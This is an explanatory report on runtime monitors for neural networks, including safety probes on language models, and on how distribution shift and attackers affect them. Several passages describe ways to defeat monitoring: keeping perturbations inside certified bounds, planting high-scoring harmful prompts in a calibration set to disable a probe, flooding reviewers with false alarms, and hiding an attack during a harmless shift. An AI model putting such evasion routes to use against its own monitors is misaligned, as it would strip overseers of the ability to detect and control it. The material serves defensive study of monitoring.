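In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) describes a case of this problem outside standard datasets. A network at the car-parts maker Denso used camera images to choose points for a vehicle to steer towards on a laboratory race track. Its range monitor gave too many false alarms, partly because the light changed slightly during the day. Widening the ranges with additional validation images didn't solve the problem. Cheng considers a false positive rate of 1% unacceptable for automated driving.

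Cheng's solution was to account for small input changes when building the monitor. For each training image, interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest values each monitored activation could take if the inputs changed by up to Δ. The monitor then records a range covering all these values, so it can't raise a false alarm on any input within Δ of a training image.

The best ordinary monitor had a false positive rate of 0.62%. Allowing for small changes reduced it to 0.125%, and the monitor still detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often. This was a preliminary test on one laboratory track, and Cheng gives no exact detection rates for those conditions. At 30 camera frames a second, a rate of 0.125% would still produce a false alarm about every 27 seconds on average. Some other monitors had no false alarms, but they gave very few warnings of any kind.

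The calculation is almost the same as CTT's, but with the opposite aim. CTT's training aims to push activations above the threshold when an input changes by up to ε, whereas Cheng sets the limits so that a change of up to Δ never pushes activations past them. This guarantee also covers changes made by an attacker, so if Δ applies to pixels and is at least as large as ε, an attacker can alter any training image by up to ε without setting off the alarm. The developer can instead apply Δ to the activations of a later layer. An attack that changes the pixels only slightly may then change those activations by more than Δ and still be detectable, but a change in the light may also exceed Δ and cause a false alarm.

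### Probes in language models

Some of the clearest measurements come from activation probes on language models. An activation probe is a small classifier that scores each prompt from the model's hidden activations and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Unlike a range monitor, a probe usually learns from examples of harmful prompts, but its threshold is also in the tail of the scores for ordinary prompts.

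Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyber attacks. They trained most of them on short prompts, then tried them on ordinary programming requests embedded in so much code that the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

| How the probe combines its scores | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
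|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens probably fails because a long prompt creates many more chances for a high score. The same compounding affects a detector with many units. Averaging over all tokens avoids this problem but dilutes an attack that occupies only a small part of the prompt. Averaging over ten tokens is a good compromise, and the probe that does this was trained only on short prompts. This suggests that a better way of combining activations can sometimes replace training on the new kind of input.

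Probe thresholds can also give too many false alarms on new tasks. Gao tested monitors on a language-model agent that might follow malicious instructions hidden in its data. Thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on the test tasks.

A shift can also make real attacks harder to detect, and an operator who watched only for a rise in alarms would miss this. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added a few common typing errors to each message, changing about three characters on average. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate of a probe that read a single position fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The errors lowered the scores of many malicious messages more than they raised the scores of harmless ones.

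The activations can shift even if the inputs don't change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while updating the language model underneath. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC barely changed (0.917 to 0.911). In another comparison, the false positive rate fell sharply and the detection rate halved, from 74% to 37%.

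Shire and Kim's results support the explanation based on the distribution's tail. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then calculated how many would exceed the threshold. In 90.5% of 63 comparisons, this calculation accounted for the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Many of those rates had barely changed, but the calculation also worked for 77% of the 22 that had changed substantially.

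They also used the normal-distribution formula to check whether an update had damaged the threshold. They counted a threshold as damaged if the update at least doubled or halved its false positive rate. In their first set of updates, the check flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUC flagged only 1.9% of the damaged cases. A developer who updates a network should therefore measure false alarms at the actual threshold, because a good AUC is a poor indicator of them.

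### Raising the thresholds

The simplest response to false alarms is to raise the thresholds. Suppose an attack raises a detector's score by three standard deviations on average. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate by day catches 75% of attacks. If scores rise by one standard deviation at night, raising the threshold by the same amount restores the 1% rate at night. But the detector then catches only 37% of attacks by day.

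Separate thresholds for day and night would avoid this loss if the system could reliably tell which one to use. A camera could use a clock or a light sensor. If the choice depends on the image alone, an attacker may be able to darken the image and get the looser threshold.

The choice of statistical method can also make thresholds much wider. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan recommend against assuming that activations follow a normal distribution, under which 99.7% of values are within three standard deviations of the mean. They suggest Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation and guarantees that at most 1/k² of values are more than k standard deviations from the mean. Keeping that fraction to 0.3% requires a k of about 18. A range that wide would hardly ever catch an attack, and the guarantee still fails if the mean or standard deviation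 changes.

### Recalibrating on new inputs

Recalibration means measuring the activations or scores again under the new conditions and resetting the thresholds. Shire and Kim recalibrated by running stored harmless prompts through the updated models, which brought the false positive rates back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times their target. They could reuse stored prompts because only the models had changed. At dusk the inputs change, so the developer needs new pictures that are known to be free of attacks.

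An attacker who can add inputs to the calibration set can disable the detector. Shire and Kim used 1,000 prompts and a false-alarm target of 1%, so the threshold was near the tenth-highest score. Ten harmful prompts with very high scores therefore push the threshold up to their level. With these prompts in the set, the probe flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts, down from between 37% and 71% before the updates. One planted image is enough to disable a monitor that records the highest activation, and the same is true of CTT's bounds.

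Recalibration also needs enough data. Gao gives a formula for the minimum number of independent harmless cases, m, needed to set a threshold with a false positive rate of at most α and a confidence of 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a false-alarm rate of 5% requires 59 cases, and a rate of 1% requires 299. The 0.009% rate in the base-rate example would require about 33,000. Consecutive video frames are too similar to count as independent cases, so one evening of driving may provide far fewer cases than frames. Even with enough cases, the threshold may miss attacks.

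Recalibration can't help if the shift has made attacks and ordinary inputs harder to tell apart. David and colleagues couldn't restore the probe's original performance by moving its threshold, because the scores of malicious and harmless messages overlapped more after the shift.

### Training on more varied data

A developer can include night, fog and snow in the training data from the start. For a monitor that only records activation ranges, this has the same drawback as raising the thresholds. Extra images can widen a range but never narrow it, so attacks made in clear daylight can also change activations more without being detected.

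Retraining can do better because it can change how units respond. For pixel values a and b, a unit that computes ReLU(a − b) keeps the same activation when both pixels brighten equally. If the training set includes bright and dark versions of each image, the penalty favours such units, so the network may be able to keep its tight thresholds. David and colleagues found some evidence for this in language models. Training the probe on messages with typing errors recovered 8.4 of the 12 percentage points it had lost, without reducing its performance on clean messages.

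The main drawbacks of training on shifted inputs are that it is expensive and that developers must anticipate the shift. For Kramár and colleagues, including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. Developers may also overlook some shifts, for example by including images taken in fog but not images taken through a scratched lens.

### Tolerating a few violations

Some monitors raise an alarm only when several activations are out of range. In the earlier example with 100 independent units, tolerating two violations reduced the false positive rate from 26% to 0.35%.

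A shift largely removes this advantage because it moves many units at once. Suppose the limits in that example are upper limits and every activation rises by one standard deviation. Each unit then exceeds its limit on 4% of inputs instead of 0.3%. A typical input has four violations, and the detector flags about 77% of ordinary inputs. To prevent this, the developer would have to allow many more violations per input, and an attacker could use that allowance too.

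### Watching a stream of inputs

A monitor can also look for a lasting change across many inputs instead of judging each one separately. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes a method that does this. When a camera's angle changed, the method detected the change in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 time steps, and it gave no false alarms in another 100 trials without a change. In 300 simulated runs of a taxiing aircraft, it raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67% per run. The rate per image would be much lower, since each run contains many images.

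But a monitor that needs about 22 images to react can miss an attack that uses only one. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan stress reaction time in driving and give the example of a system that processes ten frames a second. At that rate, 22 frames take 2.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 30 metres. Stream monitoring is therefore better suited to detecting nightfall or a loose camera than to detecting a single altered road sign. It could run alongside a range detector and help the operator understand a sudden rise in alarms.

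### False alarms on purpose

An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. This is much easier than evading the detector, because the attacker doesn't have to change the label or keep the alteration small. Pushing one activation above its threshold is enough. An attacker who doesn't know the network could try printed patterns or a bright lamp until one triggers an alarm.

Anderson and Shumailov call one version of this attack "stress jamming". An opponent fills an area with adversarial images so that detectors, working as intended, switch robots or vehicles into a cautious mode. Because such images often transfer between networks, the attack could affect many machines at once. Anderson and Shumailov warn that an image that makes cars slow down and stop could cause chaos in city traffic.

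An attacker may also trigger false alarms to make people stop paying attention to them. Suppose a bank clerk can check 100 suspicious cheques a day, and an attacker submits enough strange but harmless ones to cause 1,000 alarms in a day. If the clerk chooses at random, a fraudulent cheque that raises an alarm has only about a one in ten chance of being checked. The bank may also raise the thresholds to reduce the workload, which makes later fraud easier. It could prevent this by limiting how many cheques it accepts from each customer, but a city can't similarly limit how many people in patterned T-shirts pass in front of a car's camera.

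### Treating the alarm as a sign of unfamiliar input

In their 2021 article on situational awareness, Anderson and Shumailov treat a broken taboo as a sign that the network has met inputs unlike its training data, whatever the cause. The system can then operate more cautiously, as an animal becomes alert in a place that feels dangerous. They argue that a fragile component can be useful because, like a canary in a mine, it reacts before the rest of the system is in danger.

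On this view, an alarm at dusk isn't necessarily false. If the network was trained on few dark pictures, its labels are probably less reliable, so it makes sense for the car to slow down. The warnings about ice and darkness on Cheng's race track were useful even though nobody was attacking. Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, likewise count it as an advantage that their adversarial-example detector also reacts to image alterations that make the classifier less accurate.

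The argument is strongest when unfamiliar inputs cause errors and the cautious response causes little inconvenience. If a phone's owner unlocks it 50 times a day, a false positive rate of 1% means an extra passcode request every other day. If winter clothing raises the rate to 9.2%, there are four or five extra requests a day, which is annoying but leaves the phone usable. But if face recognition still works well with winter clothing, the extra requests bring no benefit, and the owner may turn the feature off.

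Responding cautiously is harder for a car. Anderson and Shumailov note that some countries already require automated vehicles to have a safety system that slows and stops them without changing lane if they become confused. They add that even this is difficult, because vehicles often lose track of their lane at roadworks. Slowing slightly after a weak warning is reasonable, but stopping in traffic whenever an activation exceeds its threshold could cause an accident. A car that treats darkness as an emergency would also be useless for hours every night.

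Anderson and Shumailov recognise that constant alertness has a downside, and compare it to chronic stress in people. Anderson makes the same point in a talk, but also argues that alarms are often cheaper than making a system robust. The cost of alarms has to include the cost of responding to them. A threshold check takes almost no computation, but responding to the 92,000 false alarms in the base-rate example could require a large staff.

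### When the cause matters

A car can slow down without knowing whether fog or an attacker set off the alarm, but the operator needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. After a real attack, a manufacturer using Sitatapatra might retrain its networks with new keys, and a bank might block an account. Both would be expensive mistakes if the cause was a new camera. The usual response to a harmless shift is to recalibrate on recent inputs, but if those inputs contain attacks, the new ranges will accept similar attacks. Telling shift from attack therefore matters most when a system recalibrates automatically.

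A single image may not contain enough information to distinguish a deliberate change from an accidental one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that adversarial examples and errors on randomly altered images are two forms of the same phenomenon. If so, both kinds of image may disturb a network in similar ways. *Discerning the Chaos* (2024) describes a detector designed to separate deliberate changes from accidental ones, but an attacker who knows about it could try to make an attack resemble ordinary noise, just as other attackers imitate ordinary activations.

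Information from outside the image is harder to fake. If every camera on a road triggers an alarm as fog arrives, the weather is the likely cause, whereas repeated alarms from one customer's account are more suspicious. An operator can also run stored, trusted images through the network. If their activations have changed too, the fault is in the network or its hardware.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) automates part of this diagnosis by running separate stream monitors for sensor damage, a changed environment and a change in brightness. The first monitor to react indicates the cause. The diagnosis was correct for all the environment shifts and 89% of the brightness shifts, but the method only distinguishes between kinds of shift its designers anticipated. It also doesn't rule out an attack during a real shift. An attacker who waits for fog can hide one altered image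 among thousands of harmless alarms, because the operator will attribute them all to the fog.
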